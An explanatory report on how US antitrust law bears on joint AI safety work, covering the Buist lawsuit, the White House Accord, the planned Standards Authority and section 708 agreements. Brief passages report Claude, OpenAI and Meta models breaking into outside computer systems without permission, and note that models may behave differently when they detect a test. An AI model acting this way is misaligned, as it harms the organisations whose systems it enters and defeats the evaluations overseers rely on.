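US antitrust law limits what competing companies may agree among themselves, a restriction that did not apply to the American ambassador and general in Kabul when they signed a joint campaign plan. If companies write a joint plan, it can become evidence of an unlawful agreement. A plan for joint pacing would need a numerical limit, commitments from several rivals and a way to detect cheating, all of which would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had agreed to compete less.

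Economists study cartels with the same repeated game that describes two developers slowing down together. Evaluators who checked that developers kept to a shared limit on AI development would make the agreement more stable, much as audits of members' sales stabilise a price-fixing cartel. The developers would say their aim is different, but antitrust law gives a good aim only limited weight.

### The Sherman Act

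Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. It covers only joint conduct, so a company that delays its own model does not violate it. Almost every contract restrains someone, and since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable:

- **Outright illegality**, which lawyers call the per se rule, applies to agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The plaintiff has to prove the agreement but not its effects, and the court will not listen to justifications. The Justice Department can also prosecute, and executives can go to prison.
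- **The rule of reason** applies to most other agreements, including most joint research. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants can then show a benefit to competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

A court might or might not treat joint pacing as automatically illegal. It resembles a limit on output, though the companies would restrict how quickly their products improve rather than how many they sell. But judges usually reserve automatic illegality for practices they know well, and they have never ruled on an agreement to slow AI.

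The closest precedents are two cases against carmakers. In 1969 the Justice Department alleged that the four largest US carmakers and their trade association had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies had presented the arrangement as joint research. They settled, so no court decided which test applied. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. In both cases the alleged agreement made products more harmful, whereas AI developers would be slowing down to make theirs safer.

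### Safety as a defence

That difference may not help them much because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a customer who had not yet chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public.

The justices accepted that bad engineering could be dangerous, but they rejected the defence. Congress had decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so a defendant could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition was harmful. The justices thought that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the law, and that only Congress could make one.

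The ruling leaves room for cooperation that improves a product. Two developers that test each other's models may find flaws sooner and sell safer models. A court can count that as a benefit to customers.

Joint pacing is harder to defend. Its supporters say that competition forces developers to move faster than is safe, which is close to the engineers' argument about prices. A dangerous model might also harm people who aren't its customers, and their safety is hard to weigh under a test designed to measure effects on a market. A court would probably be more sympathetic to a short delay while several companies fixed a shared weakness than to a general limit on progress.

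### The complaint against four developers

Four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in federal court in northern California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok and want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

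They allege that the companies reached an agreement in four stages:

1. **July 2026.** Senior employees of several developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.
2. **12 September.** Amodei proposed coordination across the industry. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer.
3. **The same day.** Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably in public, which the plaintiffs treat as acceptance.
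4. **15 September.** OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed the company's talks with Anthropic and Google.

As Stan pointed out, the plaintiffs rely entirely on press reports and public statements by named executives. They have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

The plaintiffs say that subscribers get less for their money if the companies' products improve more slowly than they would under competition. They want a jury trial, a court order against the alleged agreement, and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

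Much like Karpf, the plaintiffs dispute the companies' right to set the pace for everyone. They do not argue that the companies invented their safety concerns. According to Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026), they also do not object to a developer slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful technology companies controlled its safety.

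The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. By early December 2026, they did not appear to have filed a public answer, and the court did not appear to have ruled.

### Public statements as evidence

The plaintiffs must first persuade the judge that they have described a plausible agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, because each company may have made the same decision independently.

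An older case, *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), helps them more. A cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all of them and asked them to impose restrictions on other cinemas. The court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had negotiated with one another, because each had accepted the invitation knowing that the plan needed the others too. An essay addressed to the whole industry, with public replies from rivals, has some of the same features.

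However, the distributors had carried out important parts of the plan, while none of the AI executives' replies to Amodei committed a company to slow down. The talks that Lehane mentioned could be more important, but the companies may have discussed only testing or attacks by outsiders. If the judge lets the case continue, the plaintiffs could demand emails and minutes to find out what was discussed, which would be expensive for the companies even if they won.

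The plaintiffs may also struggle to prove a loss. OpenAI released a new model in November, and Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay to a training run would barely slow progress. Anthropic was free to order that delay on its own, but the plaintiffs could still present it as evidence that the company was carrying out its part of a common plan. Once a joint proposal exists, it can create legal difficulties even for a safety measure that a company takes independently.

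Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's statement as evidence that the companies knew their coordination might be illegal, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway. The Supreme Court has protected joint requests to the government from antitrust liability since 1961, but judges can still admit such requests as evidence of the companies' purpose. A lawyer might therefore advise a developer to say as little as possible about joint safety work, although the public has good reason to want to know about it.

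### The request for an exemption

The companies have proposed an antitrust exemption to both Congress and federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Amodei asked for a narrower one in his essay. The difference matters because permission to discuss safety would not necessarily include permission to agree on how fast to develop models.

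In business slang, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out, so the administration is accusing the leading developers of wanting to protect their position. An exemption could protect it if the companies used the exemption to agree on requirements that only large firms could afford. A limit on the leaders alone would have the opposite effect, because it would give smaller rivals time to catch up.

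Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the companies' sincerity. They were asking for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. The requests can be consistent if the companies want to coordinate until Congress passes a law. But regulation that set the same limit for everyone would greatly reduce their need for an antitrust exemption, so Ferguson had reason to ask why they wanted both.

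Congress does not look like an easier route. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who often criticizes technology companies, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for them. He feared they would use it to collude and stifle competition.

Some critics want safety talks without the exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse" and argue for structuring the talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". A private structure could not give the companies antitrust immunity, but it could keep a discussion of tests and attacks from turning into one about release dates.

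In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), for which it had asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful.

One contributor pointed out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In a well-known case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The proposal lost by four votes. Other contributors doubted that Congress could write a good exemption for a technology that changes so quickly. Agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a statute.

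The panel disagreed about how much existing law permits. Several members thought the rule of reason could distinguish useful safety cooperation from a restraint on competition. Another replied that agencies should not weigh safety against lost competition, and that the *Professional Engineers* ruling might forbid them to. The published answers are anonymous and come from experts the Chamber selected, so they are more useful as arguments than as a measure of antitrust lawyers' opinions.

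### Which safety work carries the most risk

Much of the public argument concerns pacing, but developers might also cooperate in other ways. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists several, including cross-testing, sharing incidents and methods, setting standards, and pooling computing power for safety work. He groups the possible antitrust concerns into output restrictions, price fixing, market allocation and the sharing of competitively sensitive information.

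Felstead also argues that even an unfounded fear of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic had already asked US regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allowed.

The table applies these concerns to the five kinds of shared safety work. The risk levels are inferences from the general rules, because no court has ruled on any of these arrangements between AI developers.

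| Shared safety work | Main antitrust concern | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging threat reports | A report might reveal a company's plans or unreleased abilities. | Low for attacks by outsiders, higher for capabilities of concern |
| Testing one another's models | Testers might learn commercially sensitive information. | Low for released models, moderate for unreleased ones |
| Common incident rules | Companies might agree to disclose less than they would have done alone, or reveal their development plans. | Low to moderate |
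| Common test and audit standards | Large companies might choose tests that exclude smaller rivals, or agree not to release models that fail. | Moderate |
| Joint pacing | Rivals would agree to improve their products more slowly. | High |

Ranking joint safety plans by antitrust risk gives almost the same order as ranking them by commercial cost. This is expected, because antitrust law protects the competition that companies find expensive to give up.

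The details of an arrangement can raise or lower its legal risk. Suppose five developers adopt the same test for whether a model helps with biological weapons. They share a common measurement if each decides for itself what to do about a model that fails, but if they promise one another to withhold any such model, the standard becomes a form of joint pacing. That promise would give each company more confidence that its rivals would not gain from releasing a dangerous model, but it would also make the arrangement much easier to attack in court. Similarly, pooling computing power is low risk when the companies use it only for safety research, but high risk if the agreement also limits what they do with their own chips.

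### Letters from the antitrust agencies

Companies can have some protection without a new exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives frontier developers more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests, with varying degrees of protection and oversight.

The quickest option is a business review letter. Companies describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In July 2020 the department told Eli Lilly and five other drug companies that it would not oppose their plan to share information about factories and materials for making COVID-19 antibody treatments. The companies had agreed not to exchange prices. A similar letter could cover a cross-testing programme in which AI developers did not discuss release dates.

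The FTC's advisory opinions work in a similar way. Either agency can change its mind later, and neither can stop consumers from suing. The guidance that most of the Chamber's panel favoured would therefore not have prevented *Buist*, although a judge might have found a favourable letter persuasive. In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less official advice. One panel member hoped for prompt answers to requests for letters, and another had little confidence in the current agencies. Ferguson's doubts give developers some reason to expect the FTC to be sceptical.

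### Laws on joint research and standards

Congress has reduced the antitrust risk of some cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984 and was later expanded, requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing an agreement would also owe only actual damages, instead of triple, if they lost a lawsuit. The Act would suit a joint project to build safety tests or study how models deceive their overseers.

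The same act would do little for pacing, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict the participants' other research, except where the restriction is needed to protect confidential information they contributed. Developers could use it for joint safety research, but not for agreements to do less capabilities research.

A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organisations that develop voluntary standards, if they use open and balanced procedures. It does not protect the companies that take part in those organisations. A standards body could publish a test for dangerous capabilities with less risk of treble damages, but developers that used its meetings to agree on a release schedule would still be exposed to them.

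A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, permits competitors to exchange information about cyber threats and defences. It probably covers many attacks on AI models, but not a discovery that a model can help design a biological weapon. The act's original term ended in September 2025, and Congress then renewed it only for short periods, so it is an unreliable basis for a permanent exchange.

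### Voluntary agreements under section 708

The strongest existing protection comes from section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president mobilise private industry for national defence. Under section 708, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors and give them a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, but section 708 is exempt.

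An agreement goes through several stages:

1. **A finding.** The president, or an official with delegated authority, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness.
2. **Consultation.** The sponsoring official consults the attorney general and the FTC chair, and needs the attorney general's approval before approaching companies.
3. **Drafting.** Companies and other interested parties meet to develop the agreement. The official announces the meetings in advance and chairs them, and someone keeps a full transcript. The official can close a meeting to protect secrets.
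4. **Approval.** The sponsor approves the text. The attorney general must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve its purpose.
5. **Supervision.** The companies keep records that the sponsor, the Justice Department and the FTC can inspect. The attorney general can change or end the agreement, which otherwise lasts up to five years before it needs renewal.

The defence protects only what companies do to develop or carry out the agreement. They lose it if they break the procedures or use the agreement as cover for an antitrust violation.

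The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used this procedure during the pandemic. It held a public meeting in May 2020 on how competing companies could make and distribute medical supplies together, and its agreement took effect on 17 August. More detailed plans of action followed for supplies such as protective equipment and diagnostic tests. FEMA could collect sensitive information from the companies and combine it before sharing it among them, a role like that of the task force in Key West. The agreement's five-year term ended in August 2025.

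The pandemic agreement took effect five months after the president declared a national emergency. By then the Justice Department, which had promised to answer urgent requests within seven days, had already issued business review letters to medical distributors. Section 708 therefore suits arrangements that companies prepare before a crisis better than ones they need immediately. The US Maritime Administration has used it that way since the 1990s, through a standing agreement under which shipping companies promise to provide vessels to the military in an emergency and get priority for its peacetime cargo in return.

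### Could section 708 cover AI safety?

An agreement on threat reports or emergency testing would probably fit best. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which a group of AI agents would threaten if it attacked power or communications networks. FEMA's example also suggests that a government office could help developers share sensitive findings by collecting each developer's results and passing on only what the others needed.

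Joint pacing would be a much harder case. The pandemic and shipping agreements were meant to provide more supplies or ships, while AI developers would be asking to provide less. The attorney general would have to conclude that nothing less restrictive would work, but a regulator could achieve the same slowdown by setting a separate limit for each company. The present administration opposes a slowdown and calls the exemption request moat-digging, so it is unlikely to sponsor a joint pacing agreement.

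The protection also stops at the US border. A section 708 agreement is no defence under European competition law.

Even so, the procedure could make cheating easier to detect as well as remove a legal risk. A government sponsor with access to each company's records could check them without revealing one company's secrets to its rivals. The sponsor could not fine a company for slowing down less than it had promised, because section 708 permits cooperation without requiring it.

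| Question | A section 708 agreement between AI developers |
|---|---|
| Who can settle a dispute? | The sponsoring official chairs the meetings and can refuse to approve a plan. The attorney general can change or end the agreement, but neither can use section 708 to make a company cooperate. |
| Who writes the plan, and whom does it bind? | The companies and the sponsor develop it together. It covers only companies that choose to join, within the limits the government approves. |
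| Who controls the people and equipment? | Each company keeps control of its own researchers, models and computing power. |
| Who can see what the others are doing? | The sponsor, the Justice Department and the FTC can inspect records of the joint work. Rivals see only what the agreement allows. |
| What happens to a participant that leaves? | It loses antitrust protection for later joint work, but can return to developing models at its own pace. |

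## The White House Accord and the planned Standards Authority

Two new arrangements brought rival AI developers together in autumn 2026, both without the legal protection of section 708. President Trump persuaded six companies to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short list of safety promises, but gave nobody the power to enforce them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a private body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would write more detailed rules. The three companies had no authority over their competitors.

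### Six companies and four layers of control

Trump and the companies signed the accord on 29 September. As Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the companies' signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now SpaceX's AI division) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

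The text fills one page, with the signatures on another. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including dangers from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that its models do not break into computer systems.
2. **An internal check.** A team inside the company tests whether the controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they reveal.
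3. **An external check.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from all these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

The promise about break-ins came after Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta reported incidents of their own. The first layer covers training, so it goes further than Huang's proposal two weeks earlier to withhold unsafe products.

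The layers describe who should check a developer's safeguards, but not how strong the safeguards must be. A company could set up all four layers and still release a model that a more cautious rival would withhold. The joint plan for Afghanistan had a similar gap on troop numbers.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord created no new legal duties, although the signatories accepted that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

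Trump set no deadline like the one President Johnson gave the civilian agencies in Saigon. A vague reference to future legislation gives the companies little reason to do more than the minimum, especially since Trump, who would have to sign the legislation, prefers self-policing.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and good practice, which makes the accord the beginning of a coordinating committee. An invitation from the president does not protect such meetings from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the companies had not obtained approval through the procedure Congress had set.

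### What the signatories have done since

The clearest evidence of compliance is for the third layer. Since the signing, Anthropic and OpenAI have both made arrangements with outside evaluators. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce also fits the fourth layer, because the report will go to a board committee. But both companies had promised on 12 September, more than two weeks before the signing, to admit evaluators, so the accord may have changed little.

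It is unclear how far Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI division and Nvidia have complied. Published accounts of the accord mention no deadline, no duty to report progress and no official assigned to check. A company could therefore neglect a layer without the public or its rivals finding out.

A layer can also fail even when it formally exists. On the day of the signing, as Basu noted, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team with a direct line to independent directors might have gotten those warnings to the board despite the executives. But OpenAI's board had set up a safety committee in 2024, and that was evidently not enough.

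### How a federal plan became a private one

The Standards Authority began as a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. On 14 July he proposed a US-led organisation with government backing, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for American brokers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States.

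Sam Altman and Amodei also published plans for regulation. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), all three men wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role.

The White House took the idea seriously enough to review a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Officials also drafted an executive order, but it stalled. There are two accounts of why:

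- The draft did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.
- Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it publicly, according to the Chinese journalist 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

Both could be true, since officials may have listened to Zuckerberg and Huang. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) cited reports that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against a standards body. Both executives later signed the accord, which placed much lighter demands on their companies than a federal regulator would have.

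李 reported that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. The agencies in Saigon had been given similar freedom at Warrenton and failed to agree. The three AI companies have at least agreed on the outline of a new body, but they have not yet had to agree on a rule that would burden one of them more than the others.

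The talks that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September had started before Amodei published his essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that they grew out of Hassabis's proposal. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December they did not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or any rules.

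### What the Standards Authority would do

People familiar with the plan described four main tasks:

- **Tests before release.** The authority would support outside organisations that test a model before a developer releases it.
- **Incident reports.** It would write rules for how developers report safety and security failures.
- **Standards of practice.** It would turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific requirements.
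- **Qualified auditors.** It would decide what qualifications someone needs to audit a model or a developer.

The authority would therefore work on common incident rules and common test and audit standards, the two areas where the Frontier Model Forum has made the least progress towards binding commitments. The fourth task could also help fill the gap Anthropic has acknowledged in standards for embedded evaluators. The reported tasks do not include setting a joint pace of development.

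The companies had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let it assess early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Some members of the group planning the authority thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted to add their own.

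A private tester might find it easier to hire specialists, most of whom work in industry. But it would hold unreleased models, or detailed findings about them, from several developers. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that such a body would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that some of its findings might be national security secrets. FINRA rarely has that problem with brokers' records.

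The companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Others discussed for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. The planning group also considered Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, as scientific advisers. It had not contacted everyone under consideration.

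Barnes and Christiano know the subject unusually well, but either appointment would create a conflict of interest. METR would have an interest in the qualifications the authority set for auditors, and Christiano would help set standards for a company whose foundation he helps govern. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because there are few independent specialists.

### Members, outsiders and enforcement

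The authority would set the threshold above which models need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, will probably stay outside the first round. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. 李 reported that the companies had not decided who could join.

Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to smaller competitors, particularly those with open models. Its founders would be tempted to choose tests that their own models pass easily. But if Meta or another large developer stayed outside and improved quickly, the members would lose business by keeping to stricter rules and might relax them.

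The companies had not explained how they would enforce the standards either. Microsoft founder Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. At a conference in Amsterdam, Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who later worked for Meta, criticised self-policing by AI developers, Stan reported. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and politicians sometimes create new bodies just to answer public concern.

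In the companies' defence, they first wanted federal oversight and turned to a private body when the draft order stalled. Standards they develop now could also give a future regulator a starting point. But the history of voluntary promises is discouraging. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers have weakened safety commitments over the past year, and argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them.

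### Would the authority resemble FINRA?

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, and monitors markets for manipulation. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. The planned authority would also be private, but much of FINRA's power comes from securities law.

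| Source of FINRA's power | How it works for brokers | The planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | A broker that deals with the public must by law join a registered association. FINRA is the only one. | No law would require a developer to join. |
| Penalties | FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member. An expelled firm generally has to stop selling securities to the public. | The founders have not announced any penalties. Members could agree to fines by contract, but an expelled developer could still sell its models. |
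| Federal oversight | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. | The companies plan to operate without government oversight. |

The authority would therefore lack the first and third of these powers, and might have a weaker version of the second. Expulsion would free a developer from the rules it had broken. The threat of expulsion might still deter developers somewhat if insurers or large customers refused to use models without the authority's approval. The US government could create a stronger incentive by making that approval a condition of its own purchases.

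FINRA's early history is more encouraging for a voluntary body. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, registered in 1939 under a 1938 law, and membership was voluntary. The law let members refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so a firm that stayed out could lose a lot of business. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. Hassabis suggested that participation could similarly start as voluntary and later become required, although the brokers' association had the support of a statute from the beginning.

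Without such a statute, AI companies that treated outsiders worse could face an antitrust lawsuit. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange had violated antitrust law by ordering its members to cut their private telephone connections to a Texas securities dealer without telling him why. One reason was that the SEC had no power to review such decisions, so nobody could make the exchange act fairly. Government supervision thus protects a self-regulator from some lawsuits as well as restraining it.

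Even FINRA cannot always expel a member by itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that the Constitution does not allow a private body to expel a member without government review.

The Standards Authority would also depend more on each member than FINRA does. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and can lose one without much effect on its budget. If three founders shared the Standards Authority's costs equally, a dispute with one of them would threaten a third of its income. The Council on Foreign Relations compares companies that pay for their own evaluation to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Public representatives outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, but critics worry that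 the public representatives can also develop conflicts of interest.

To reduce this danger, the council's three contributors suggest that AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for writing standards. They also point out that the science of testing frontier models is not yet settled. A broker's trades leave records that an examiner can check against a rule, while an AI model can behave differently after an update or when it detects a test. The authority would have that problem even if Congress gave it all of FINRA's powers.

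### What the US government can already do

Although AI has no regulator like FINRA, federal and state officials already have several powers over developers. They use these powers on each company separately rather than to organise work between companies.

The Defense Department has used its power as a customer against Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, four days before Amodei signed the accord. A court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

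This case shows that losing the government's business is a serious threat, and that officials may use it to remove a developer's limits instead of strengthening them. A safety standard tied to procurement would need protection from the government's wishes as a buyer.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, including misleading statements about safety. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, according to Axios. An FTC case can end in an order that lasts many years but binds only the company involved.

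California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to all the largest frontier developers. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

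Each company complies with SB 53 on its own, and the law does not require companies to test one another's models or share what they learn. But it sets a common deadline for reporting incidents, which the Frontier Model Forum has not done. Legislators can therefore achieve some of the aims of joint safety work by imposing the same duty on every company.

Federal testing before release is weaker. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a review of the most capable models, but companies choose whether to take part, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Biden's earlier order required developers to give the government their safety test results, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for that requirement, so a future president might be able to restore it without a new law if Congress kept the relevant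 part of the act in force.

One provision of the June order comes closer to coordinating joint work. According to the consulting firm EY, the Treasury Department is to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing fixes. AI developers could contribute, since their models find such flaws quickly. But the clearinghouse covers software vulnerabilities in general, and would not decide whether an AI model was safe to train or release.

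None of these powers would let a federal official direct several developers in an emergency the way the Coast Guard directed BP's response to the oil spill. The government can question a developer, refuse to buy from it or take it to court. Developers would still have to agree among themselves to lend researchers to a shared project or stop training at the same time.

### Proposals for a common authority

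Several proposals would give the government more control. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they take part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Congress did not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January if Congress does not act. Hawley's support for the bill helps explain why he opposes an antitrust exemption, since he wants the government to set the limits.

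ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal regulator that would use evidence from companies, government scientists and independent researchers to set minimum standards, and could never lower them. If an imminent threat developed faster than the standards, the government could intervene under an emergency power, subject to prompt court review. That power would settle who can order a delay when companies disagree about the danger, which both the accord and the plans for the Standards Authority leave open. Amodei's legislative principles would also let an agency block dangerous models.

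The White House (2026) has proposed a national policy framework for AI, but it cannot bind developers until Congress acts. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the administration has become more cautious since July 2025, when it preferred a hands-off approach to winning a race with China. The draft order's failure suggests that this caution has limits.

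The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. An amendment in July postponed the act's separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring.

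The EU rules apply to American companies that offer models in Europe, so these companies share a regulator for part of their business. The Commission can hold each of them to the same duties but cannot put their researchers under one plan. An American standards body would also have to persuade European and Asian governments to accept its tests. Stan reported that the EU and 21 national governments jointly asked in September for the most advanced AI to come under international supervision. This suggests that they will not leave the matter to three American companies.

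### The five questions for the accord and the authority

| Question | White House Accord | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can settle a dispute? | Nobody has a formal power to do so. Trump could put pressure on the signatories but could not use the accord to overrule them. | The companies have not announced a procedure. A board or arbitrator could decide if members agreed to one by contract. |
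| Who writes the plan, and whom does it bind? | The accord binds six companies morally but not legally. They are supposed to develop standards at regular meetings. | The three founders are planning it. Its standards would bind only companies that agreed to follow them. |
| Who controls the people and equipment? | Each company keeps control of its own staff, models and computing power. | The same would be true, although the authority might employ its own testers. |
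| Who can see what the others are doing? | Outside auditors and a company's own directors should see its controls. Rivals have no right to see them. | The authority could receive test results and incident reports. The companies have not said what it would share. |
| What happens to a participant that leaves? | It would face criticism and perhaps the president's anger, but no set penalty. | It would lose any approval the authority had given it but could continue to develop and sell models. |
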